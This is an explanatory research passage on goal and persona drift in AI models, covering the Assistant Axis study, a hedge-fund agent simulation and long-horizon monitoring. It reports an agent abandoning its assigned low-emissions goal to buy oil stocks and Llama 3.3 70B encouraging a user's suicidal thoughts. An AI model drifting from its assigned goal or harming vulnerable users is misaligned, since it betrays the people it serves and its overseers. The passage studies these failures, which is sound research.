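Ordinary conversations may have no assigned task to depart from, but researchers can measure whether a model stays in its usual assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for its usual helpful assistant. This gave them a direction, the *Assistant Axis*, along which they could measure how assistant-like each reply was.

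Other AI models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Moving away from the usual character made harmful answers more likely but didn't guarantee them. When Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and then made a harmful request, the distance of its activations from those of its usual assistant character accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often it complied. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Preventing the activations from moving too far along the axis cut harmful answers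 to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, so the shift seems to be part of the cause.

Lu and colleagues also asked whether the character drifts gradually or depends on each new message. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

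The regression doesn't establish this, because messages within a conversation resemble each other. A message about grief probably follows other emotional messages, so it would predict the model's position even if the earlier messages had mostly determined that position. A better test would be to send the model the tenth message without the nine before it.

### Is it a new goal or a longer history?

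An agent that starts out minimizing emissions and ends up buying oil stocks can be described as having acquired a new goal, or as having followed a single policy that responds differently to long histories than to short ones. Under the second description, nothing has drifted, and the earlier tests didn't cover long histories.

A simple model shows how a fixed policy could produce this behavior. Suppose the system prompt sets the initial odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the assigned goal, and each past step toward another goal halves those odds. After five such steps, the agent still follows its assigned goal 97% of the time. After ten, it is equally likely to follow either goal, and after 20, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the other goal. Someone who tested only the first five steps would miss the problem.

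If the new goal belongs to the agent and not to the text in front of it, the two views make different predictions:

| Test | The agent has a new goal | A fixed policy responds to its history |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the context and all stored memory | It keeps the new goal | It returns to the assigned goal |
| Give the same history to a fresh copy | The copy pursues the assigned goal | The copy behaves as the first agent did |

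For a model with fixed weights, the second view must be right about both tests, apart from chance differences between runs. Only the model's context and stored memory carry information from earlier steps, and at each new step the same unchanged function in effect processes the whole history again. Each new run in the hedge-fund simulation starts with a cleared context, so nothing carries over from the previous run.

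Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, directly tested the effect of clearing the conversation, but on factual answers rather than goals. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer and then withdrew the claim. Clearing the conversation restored normal answers in all 14 combinations of seven small open models and two question sets. This was nearly inevitable, because the model then received almost the same text as if the conversation had never happened.

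Verbal corrections rarely worked. When the user admitted the mistake, or the model was told to ignore the earlier pressure, answers returned fully to normal in only two or three of the 14 combinations. A neutral summary of the conversation worked in 11. If the same holds for goals, telling an agent to go back to its original task is a poor substitute for starting again.

Menon and colleagues gave newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Some continued the drift and others corrected it, so whether the drift continues depends on how each model responds to the history, not on the history alone.

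A defender of the new-goal view could reply that the agent is the model and its text together, so the new goal may exist in the text. This version makes the same predictions as the fixed-policy view about clearing and replaying the text. The choice between them then depends partly on whether we count the text as part of the agent or part of its situation, as with the mouse's thirst.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent works toward the new outcome or only repeats what it did before. At the end of the hardest hedge-fund test, GPT-4o mini usually described its own goal as closer to profit than to low emissions, and nearly all the runs after an edited prompt followed a single goal. These results suggest that an agent's history can lead it to pursue a different goal consistently. But agents also imitated random strings and bought the right new stocks without selling the old ones, and these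 behaviors look more like habit.

An agent that has shifted from keeping emissions low to buying profitable oil stocks may now be pursuing profit, or it may just be copying its earlier purchases. Researchers could test which by making clean stocks the most profitable. An agent pursuing profit would start buying clean stocks, while one copying its earlier purchases would keep buying oil.

### Recovery without clearing the context

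Drift can reverse even if no one clears the context. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that it can only slow down until then, because the earlier text still influences the model after a correction. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal with GPT-4o mini's entire run still in their context. In Shnaidman's experiment, adding trusted evidence raised accuracy from 37% to 93% while the misleading conversation remained, although the evidence came from the question set itself and would rarely be available in practice.

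Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal and conversation, and found that the difference leveled off. It averaged about 15 nats for the larger of two Llama models and 17.5 for the smaller. A large difference may just mean that the model writes differently from GPT-4.1. A constant difference suggests that the model isn't moving further away, but doesn't show how well it follows the goal.

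### Agents that run for a long time

Developers have begun to see problems that short tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that existing evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and began to monitor whole runs, then restored limited access.

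This doesn't show that the model's goal had drifted. OpenAI points out that a persistent agent has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If an agent takes an unwanted action on average once every 10,000 steps, regardless of its history, a 1,000-step test has about a 90% chance of finding none, while a 50,000-step run has about a 99% chance of including at least one. To find out whether a long history makes unwanted actions more likely, an observer would have to compare the agent's rate of unwanted actions per step early and late in the run, on similar tasks.
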